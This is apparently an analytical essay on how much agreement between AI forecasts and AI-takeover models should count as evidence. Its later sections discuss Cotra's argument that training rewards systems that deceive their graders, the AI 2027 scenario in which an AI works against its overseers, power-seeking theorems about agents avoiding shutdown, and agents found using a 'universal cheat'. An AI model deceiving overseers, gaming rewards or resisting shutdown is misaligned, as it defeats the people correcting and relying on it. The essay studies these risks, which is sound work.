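The second method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift is 2x today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table shows how far the date moves when one of the guesses changes.

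| Change to one input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2x today | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x today | September 2027 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The milestone needs 32x | September 2028 |

The required uplift has the smallest effect, which is one reason the forecasters like this method best. In the full version, the forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates how much effective compute the milestone needs instead of using a fixed requirement. The doubling time also shortens as AI systems take over more of the coding.

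The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses the leading developer's annual revenue when the Automated Coder arrives. The three forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they use median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold, a revenue guess ten times higher moves the forecast date back by about 15 months.

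Revenue also depends on things other than capability, as the forecasters acknowledge, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A curve fitted to the leading company's revenue also bends when a faster-growing company takes the lead, even if neither company's growth rate has changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold.

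### What the three dates share

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and called this some reason to be somewhat more confident. He then added a fourth method, based on how fast the world is moving compared with AI 2027. That scenario, published in April 2025, had AI taking over coding 21 months later, at the start of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%. At 75%, the 21 months become 28 and the milestone moves to August 2027, while at 60% it moves to March 2028.

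The agreement makes it less likely that the date is an artefact of Kokotajlo's guess about time horizons. If he had required a time horizon of ten years instead of one, steady four-month doublings would have moved the first method's date 13 months later without changing the requirement in the other two methods. But "independently" is too strong a word, because the methods share several inputs.

All three methods use the same projection of effective compute. Suppose each method finds that the milestone needs 100 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, all three give a date two years away. If it grows only fivefold a year, all three dates move about ten months later. Halstead described the data series behind this projection as somewhat rough and said that nobody had updated them since December.

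All three also use an estimate of today's uplift, meaning how much AI already helps engineers. According to the AI Futures Project, this estimate fixes one setting in the part of the model that combines human and AI labour. The time-horizon and revenue methods replace a different setting in that part and keep this one, so an error in the uplift estimate would affect every date.

One person also chose the inputs. The forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that they tried not to look at results while choosing. Lifland made an exception for the simple uplift model, looking at its results before setting its inputs. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without doing the calculation in his head. This helps prevent adjusting inputs until they give a particular date, but it does less to limit the influence of a person's general outlook.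 Someone impressed by coding agents will tend to guess a high uplift, a short doubling time and a low requirement, each of which brings the milestone closer.

Kokotajlo's guess about doubling time partly reflects other people's opinions. In surveys at Anthropic, coding uplift went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The uplift above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The 4x figure came from the release of Mythos Preview, an AI system that was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought progress was slower. In the simple model, going from 3.5 months to five moves the date about six months later. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but it makes any later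 agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland weaker evidence, because Kokotajlo's forecast already includes some of Lifland's opinion.

The surveys are weak evidence of a growth rate. According to a footnote in the August update, the 1.25x was a median from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean. The two statistics can differ a lot even for one group. If five engineers report 1x, 1x, 1.25x, 4x and 10x, the median is 1.25x and the geometric mean is about 2.2x. Kokotajlo argued that employees' tendency to overestimate would not matter much unless it had been growing, but switching from a median to a geometric mean could have the same effect as a growing bias. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

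Other evidence on today's uplift varied widely. An experiment by METR (2026) found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. In July, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's figure that its staff were producing eight times as much code. If a researcher used to spend half the working day on code, and a standard economic formula applies, overall output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. That calculation assumes a line of code is worth as much as before. Kokotajlo's 2x is a reasonable middle estimate, but much of the evidence for anything higher came from Anthropic.

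### The spread across methods and across authors

The update supports its statement that all three methods give similar dates with Kokotajlo's results. Lifland and Halstead set their own inputs, and neither mentions agreement between the methods when explaining a personal forecast. Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were far apart:

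| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span 26 months, although all three people used the same model and much of the same evidence. Part of the difference comes from adjustments they made afterwards. Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data, and Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo brought the date forward by only a month because of the comparison with AI 2027, and became slightly more confident because the methods agreed.

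A reader can judge how much the agreement between methods should raise confidence by comparing it with the spread between authors. The model's website offers all three methods, so anyone can run them with each author's inputs. Suppose the methods agree for every author, with a standard deviation of three months. The authors' medians have a standard deviation of about 13 months. If we treat the differences between authors as an error shared by all of one author's dates, the correlation between those dates is 13² / (13² + 3²), or about 0.95, and the three dates count as only 1.03 independent ones. If the methods instead disagree under Lifland's or Halstead's inputs, their agreement was specific to Kokotajlo's guesses, and his three dates still wouldn't count as three independent ones.

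FutureSearch's forecast for AI 2027 had already shown the same pattern. The forecast date changed much more with different people than with a different method.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

The August forecasts also included predictions that could prove wrong long before the Automated Coder was due. One was the factor by which AI would be speeding up overall AI progress in late 2026, which forecasters could compare with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

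Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff concluded Anthropic was improving its AI systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

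The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The figure was 1.4 when AI systems from all developers were included. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier systems, or that Anthropic may tune its systems to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

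Unreleased systems were important to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public systems could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument is hard to defend when the unreleased systems are included.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) METR says the redactions cover "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made them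 to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

The redactions leave readers with only METR's judgement and one index. Anthropic's own estimate was similar, but it adds little because both organizations worked from Anthropic's internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. METR used the private version of the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

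### The prediction that failed

The AI Futures Project converted METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. If progress has doubled in pace and AI accounts for 80% of the change, adding the contributions gives an AI-driven factor of 1.8, and multiplying them gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then compared the 1.7x estimate with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x in November 2026.

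This counts against an intermediate prediction, but it does not show that the agreed date was wrong, because Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is still almost a year away. In August the forecasters had found that real progress was at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, but a speed-up of 1.7x is five months ahead of that scenario.

The closeness of the three dates could not have revealed this underestimate, because all three methods used the same part of the model to work out how much AI speeds up research. If that part understated the effect, all three dates would have been wrong in the same direction and would still have agreed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates than AI 2027 in large part because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would help research. METR's estimate suggests that this correction went too far.

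Estimates of today's uplift may also have been wrong. Cotra reasons that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be getting far more than a twofold speed-up.

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute is another. For overall progress to double, progress in algorithms must become roughly two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only the researchers speed up, their speed-up must be the square of that, or between four- and ninefold.
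3. After several months of faster progress the easier ideas have gone, so the figure today must be higher, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. But the calculation could have matched a wide range of reports. If researchers have a weight of only one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the second step requires cubing and gives anything from 8x to 27x. Even the low end is well above the 2x that Kokotajlo entered in August for coding, the kind of work where AI probably helps most. With an uplift of 10x, the excess is 9, and a single doubling takes it to 18. The simple uplift model would then put the Automated Coder only about five months away.

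How strongly the evidence contradicts the August model depends on which of METR's figures is right. METR's estimate that includes all developers is that progress is only 1.4 times as fast. If that is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the change, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3x. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x this year, so 1.3x would hardly be a surprise.

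A reader who fully trusted the August model should also have doubted METR's estimate. Suppose that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the AI-driven speed-up were at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it were lower. A reader who started from the model's 4% probability of a speed-up that large would end up at only 25%. The forecasters gave METR's estimate much more weight than that and looked for what was wrong with their model. They were probably right to, because they had never been as confident in the model as its 4% implied. They reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

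### New methods, one company

The November update mostly forecasts a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues used six methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, straight-line extrapolation | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
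| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures on its own research tasks |
| Software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The recent acceleration, plus workers' own estimates for the later date |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | The assumption that AI research on software will keep accelerating itself |
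| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | The August model, plus METR's estimate |

Five of the six point to 2027, and all the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. Their closer agreement is therefore mostly a shared response to one document, and a reader who has already taken METR's estimate into account would count it twice by treating that agreement as further evidence.

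The filtered model depends most directly on METR. The forecasters ran simulations with their August inputs, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would have reached a speed-up that large. Those few runs are a good guide to what comes next if their inputs were right, but if the model's structure is wrong, they may have reached 1.7x for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 moved the forecast later. The forecasters also used the filtered model to help decide which settings were plausible in the research-taste extrapolation, so those two results are not independent either.

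The extrapolation of automation levels doesn't use METR's estimates, but it relies on Anthropic's account of its own work. Chan and colleagues cite shares of largely automated work of 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% in January 2027. Neither threshold is the same as the forecasters' milestone, but the ten-month gap shows how much the choice of curve matters. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Todd that puts Anthropic's research plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". Todd also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data, so his date and the one in the table come from the same method.

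The labour-uplift method gives the latest date. The forecasters say this date may be too late because the method assumes steady exponential growth, or too early because people may exaggerate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

Almost all of this evidence comes from inside one company. If Anthropic's index overstates recent progress, then METR's estimate, the extrapolated pace and the filtered model's speed-up are all too high. The forecast dates would then all be too early, even though most of them would still fall in 2027.

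### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Data from another company could expose such an error, and in October, Google DeepMind's data pointed the other way. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One system, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

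Both reports can be true, because Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research than Google DeepMind does, or may have had better systems. The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern the leading company, so they could hold even if only one company is fast. But we would also expect a steady index at Google DeepMind if METR's result were an artefact of how Anthropic measures its own progress.

Google DeepMind's position soon became less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His statement is weaker evidence than an index because it gives no number and he has a product to promote, but it makes the October report harder to use as a counterexample.

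Some forecasters still expected a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These milestones differ from the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the dates can't be compared directly, but they are much too far apart for the different definitions to explain the whole gap. By contrast, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check whether METR considered a particular one.

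### Todd's scorecard

Most of these forecasts will not resolve for years, but shorter-term forecasts already have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of those with what happened over about 18 months. Todd's own forecasts in the table come from LEAP, a forecasting panel Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
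|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
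| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd expected more progress on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did, but still far too little. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. The mathematics forecast in the last row came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of a major solution of this kind by the end of 2027. Nobody had formally validated the September 2026 solution when Todd wrote, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

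Nearly all of these groups underestimated progress, so averaging their forecasts would have left most of the error in place. Their agreement might have looked like good evidence for slow progress at the time, because they differ in expertise and method. By Todd's account, many of Todd's own misses came from uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older one, but progress followed the faster trend. Todd had also failed to appreciate that early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

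Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about timing. Assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but it underestimated revenue. It forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

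The rows of the table are also not separate tests, because a single unexpected acceleration could explain the results on nearly all six questions. One question alone is weak evidence, since three groups whose errors were independent and equally likely to fall either way would all miss in the same direction a quarter of the time. The sample is small too. Todd made five formal forecasts in a hurry, of which three fell within the stated range and two were much too low. Most of the questions concern benchmarks or revenue, and someone can underestimate both without being wrong about when AI will replace software engineers.

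Todd switched to the faster trend at the end of 2025 and then forecast more accurately. Other forecasters can learn from the same scores. If they all make the same switch and progress then slows, their next forecasts will all be too early.

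## Agreement among models of AI takeover

Unlike timeline models, which forecast the same kind of event, takeover models may have only the outcome in common. Suppose three models each give a 10% probability of takeover by the mechanism they describe. If the mechanism is the same in all three, these are three estimates of one risk, and a reader's estimate should stay near 10%. If the mechanisms differ, each estimate is for a separate risk, and the total probability of takeover is higher than 10%.

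### Confirming a mechanism or adding a route

If a second model replaces a doubtful assumption and gets the same result, that can make readers more confident in the mechanism, but the two models still describe only one way a takeover could happen.

Each additional route to AI takeover raises the total probability of takeover, but a model of one route is not evidence for a model of another. For example, a story about an AI system that copies itself out of a data centre gives no reason to believe a story about voters who slowly lose influence. If three independent routes each have a 10% probability, the chance that none happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance of at least one is about 27%.

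Routes to takeover are rarely independent, because many depend on the same thing going wrong first. Suppose that three routes all require a premise with a probability of 20%, and that if it is true, each independently succeeds half the time. Each route then has an overall probability of 10%. If the premise is true, the probability that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the overall probability of takeover by any of the three is 0.2 × 87.5%, or 17.5%.

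| Number of models, each giving 10% | Same mechanism every time | Independent routes | Routes that share a 20% premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 20% |

The values in the last column cannot exceed 20%, however many routes people think of. A reader who wants to combine takeover models therefore needs to know which premises they share.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

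The best-known quantitative model of AI takeover is the chain of six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of takeover by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review the report. His post *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects figures from 12 of the reviewers. Their overall probabilities run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith discusses their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows figures from Carlsmith, the superforecasters and four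 reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build powerful AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
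| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | none given | 70% | 98% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** | **65%** | **2%** | **2%** | **0.00002%** |

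Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070, but expects very serious damage if someone builds and deploys unsafe ones. The engineer expects the systems to arrive and thinks people will prevent the damage. Their agreement on 2% therefore doesn't show how either should respond to new evidence. If the first premise became certain, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

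Thorstad and Kokotajlo assign similar probabilities to the first and last premises, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the middle premises. Thorstad thinks it very unlikely that safe systems will be much harder to build or that any damage will grow into permanent disempowerment.

Restating the argument in a different form is a weak check on it. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he had tried to make the versions consistent, so their results were unlikely to differ much. Trying low and high values for the six premises was more informative, because the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

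Chains like this may also give totals that are too low, because a forecaster may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true or may hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below his overall 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2% instead of 1%, though medians from different people need not multiply exactly to the overall median. Carlsmith regarded his own product as a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six premises being true, and considered adding a percentage point or two. Someone who later describes one of those other scenarios in detail should therefore not add all of its risk to his figure as if it were new.

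Carlsmith changed his mind only a little after seeing the superforecasters' answers. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower figures, and the superforecasters' written arguments did not persuade him. But he conceded in *Superforecasting the premises* that if higher figures would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. The right test of whether someone is treating agreement as evidence is whether disagreement would lower their confidence. He also said that most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it, so their agreement with him is easy to predict.

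### What the power theorems prove

Several of Carlsmith's premises depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps them achieve almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a formal version of this idea.

The agent in this model moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each one, and always follows the best possible plan. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. States that give the agent more options therefore tend to have more power. For example, suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one averages 2/3, and with ten to choose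 from it averages 10/11.

According to the theorem, keeping options open is best for "most" sets of rewards, meaning most of the ways to shuffle the same rewards among the possible outcomes. For example, an agent might be able to end up shut down, in room A or in room B, and care only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these endings. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, it avoids shutdown in 99% of the shuffles.

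Real AI systems do not plan perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of perfect planning. It requires only that changing an agent's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes, and it finds the same tendency to seek power. On turntrout, his website, Turner now calls optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and prefers the later paper. This is a good case of robustness analysis, because a critic could reasonably have attributed the first result to perfect planning.

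The later theorem still counts shuffles, though, which Thorstad (2026) objects to in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of 98 connected states, where the agent harmlessly counts sheep forever. With two rooms outside Dreamland, the highest reward falls inside it in 98% of the shuffles. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers can easily make AI safe by adding such states. But if a clever agent would see that all 98 states are much the same, the number of states was never a good basis for predicting what it will do. Nearly all the power-seeking theorems build on the original model, so they share this weakness.

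The second answer is surely right, so the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad adds that the agent could not necessarily have had the shuffled values easily. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the shuffles give a crime the highest value, but that does not mean the person avoided crime by luck.

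Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others. Like other minimal models, theirs needs a separate argument to link it to its target, in this case an argument about how training affects an AI system's goals.

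### Which premises recur

Cotra makes such an argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train one powerful AI system on many kinds of task. The people who grade its work make mistakes. If they prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth on 2% of tasks, a system that is always honest scores lower on those tasks than one that does whatever earns the best grade. Training therefore favours the second system. It behaves well while people can still correct it, but once companies have deployed many copies and rely on them, the copies may be able to gain more by taking control.

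AI 2027, the 2025 scenario whose timeline methods an earlier section described, turns a similar argument into a story. A company trains an AI system imperfectly and puts it in charge of research, and the system works against its overseers as it designs its successor. After staff find evidence of this, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using the system because it fears losing a race with China, and the system's successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company goes back to systems it can monitor, and humans keep control.

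*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a different route. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and those that keep humans involved at a higher cost are at a competitive disadvantage. Humans could lose their influence this way without a sudden advance in AI or any system plotting against them, even if each system did what its owner asked.

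Four premises recur in these models.

| Model | AI systems pursue goals | Training leaves the wrong goals | Wide deployment | Weak correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power theorems | Yes | No, rewards are shuffled | No | No |
| Cotra's argument | Yes | Yes, from flawed grading | Yes | Yes |
| AI 2027, takeover ending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of a race |
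| Gradual disempowerment | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes, because of competition |

Carlsmith, Cotra and the takeover ending of AI 2027 each need all four, so they mostly describe one mechanism. The authors also knew each other's work. Carlsmith thanked Cotra and Rohin Shah, a co-author of the first power theorem, for comments. Two of the people behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, reviewed Carlsmith's report. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows the same outline and includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. This overlap doesn't make the argument wrong, but four documents that make it do not provide four separate arguments.

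Agreement within this group provides some confirmation of the takeover mechanism. AI 2027 relies on very fast progress driven by AI research, with one company in the lead. Carlsmith's argument requires neither such fast progress nor a single leader, so the mechanism does not depend on them, although he thinks people have a better chance of stopping the damage if progress is slower.

Dropping one of the four premises usually changes the conclusion. The theorems don't cover deployment or correction, so they support a claim about incentives without implying that anyone loses control. AI 2027 has no takeover in the ending where the company corrects its mistake. Gradual disempowerment drops the first two premises and still ends with humans powerless, but nobody has seized power from them. It therefore adds a route to powerlessness that Carlsmith's figure excludes, since that figure covers only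 misaligned systems that seek power, and it doesn't support his third or fourth premise.

There are competing and related accounts of gradual AI takeover, and they also share assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of them, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that all accounts of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Several gradual scenarios could therefore fail together, just as several timeline models could.

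### Disputes over the shared premises

Thorstad's objections go beyond the theorems. A goal can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to achieve it. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that takeover models need a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would seek power even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity. The usual examples of bad training involve very simple systems and do not show this. One agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, and another put a bucket over its head so that it could see no unwatered tomatoes. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

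He is right that small failures do not establish a catastrophic one. The GPT-4o example is less convincing, because it tests whether an AI system knows what people want, which Cotra's argument already assumes. A system that understands its graders well can more easily tell them what they like to hear. The relevant evidence is how systems act when a forbidden shortcut would earn a better score, which a conversation can't reveal.

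Other critics instead dispute the models' assumptions about deployment and correction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject treating AI as if it were a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly because people and organizations had to adapt. On this view, a company would hand important decisions to an AI system only after it had proved reliable in less important ones, so people would have many chances to correct it.

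In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept more of the takeover models' premises than that comparison suggests. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable systems to remain widely available, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and they want society to become more resilient instead of relying on alignment alone. Resilience matters most where alignment has failed, so their position does not depend on training going well.

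One reply is that slow change protects people from a sudden takeover but not from gradual disempowerment, which could happen over decades of ordinary AI adoption. Another is that most of the bottlenecks are outside AI companies. A hospital needs approval for a new treatment, but an AI company can let AI systems run its research as soon as it trusts them or fears a competitor will do the same. The steep rise in automated research at Anthropic between March and August 2026 shows how fast this can happen.

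### Evidence about a premise

That rise is evidence for wide deployment, at least inside one company, and it may be more useful than another takeover model. In the earlier example, three routes share a premise with a probability of 20%, and adding a fourth route of the same kind raises the total from 17.5% to 18.75%. An observation that is four times as probable if the premise is true as if it is false would raise the premise to 50% and the total for the original three routes to almost 44%. If the observation is instead four times as probable when the premise is false, the premise falls to about 6% and the total to about 5%. Evidence about a shared premise changes every term in the sum and can lower the total as well as raise it, whereas a new model can change only its own term.

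METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, recently investigated how AI agents behaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Cotra reports that the investigators found the agents had developed a "universal cheat". This evidence about training is closer to the premise in Cotra's 2022 argument than the examples of keys and buckets are, because the agents were advanced systems and had found a general method.

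How much evidence of cheating should change a reader's estimate depends on how closely cheating is linked to seeking power. Thorstad's distinction applies here, because an agent that cheats is pursuing a better result on its task, which is very different from pursuing power over people. If a reader who shares Carlsmith's original figures thinks such evidence is twice as probable if safe systems are much harder to build as if they are not, the probability of his third premise rises from 40% to 57%, and the overall probability rises from 5% to about 7%.

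Kapoor and colleagues report that when AI agents tried to do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The researchers also see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can check and those it cannot. These findings count against the premise that AI systems can already plan and carry out long, messy projects, which a takeover would involve. They are weaker evidence about the systems that will exist in a few years, and the research group plans to repeat the test with better systems.

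People who disagree about takeover have looked for evidence of this kind. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of sceptics began with a median probability of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a concerned group began with 25%. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and looked for the events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds the most. An observation ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would raise the sceptics' probability only to 1%, but the concerned group's to 77%. To reach the concerned group's starting point, the sceptics would need an observation for which that ratio is more than 300. A new scenario built on premises they already reject could not provide such strong evidence.

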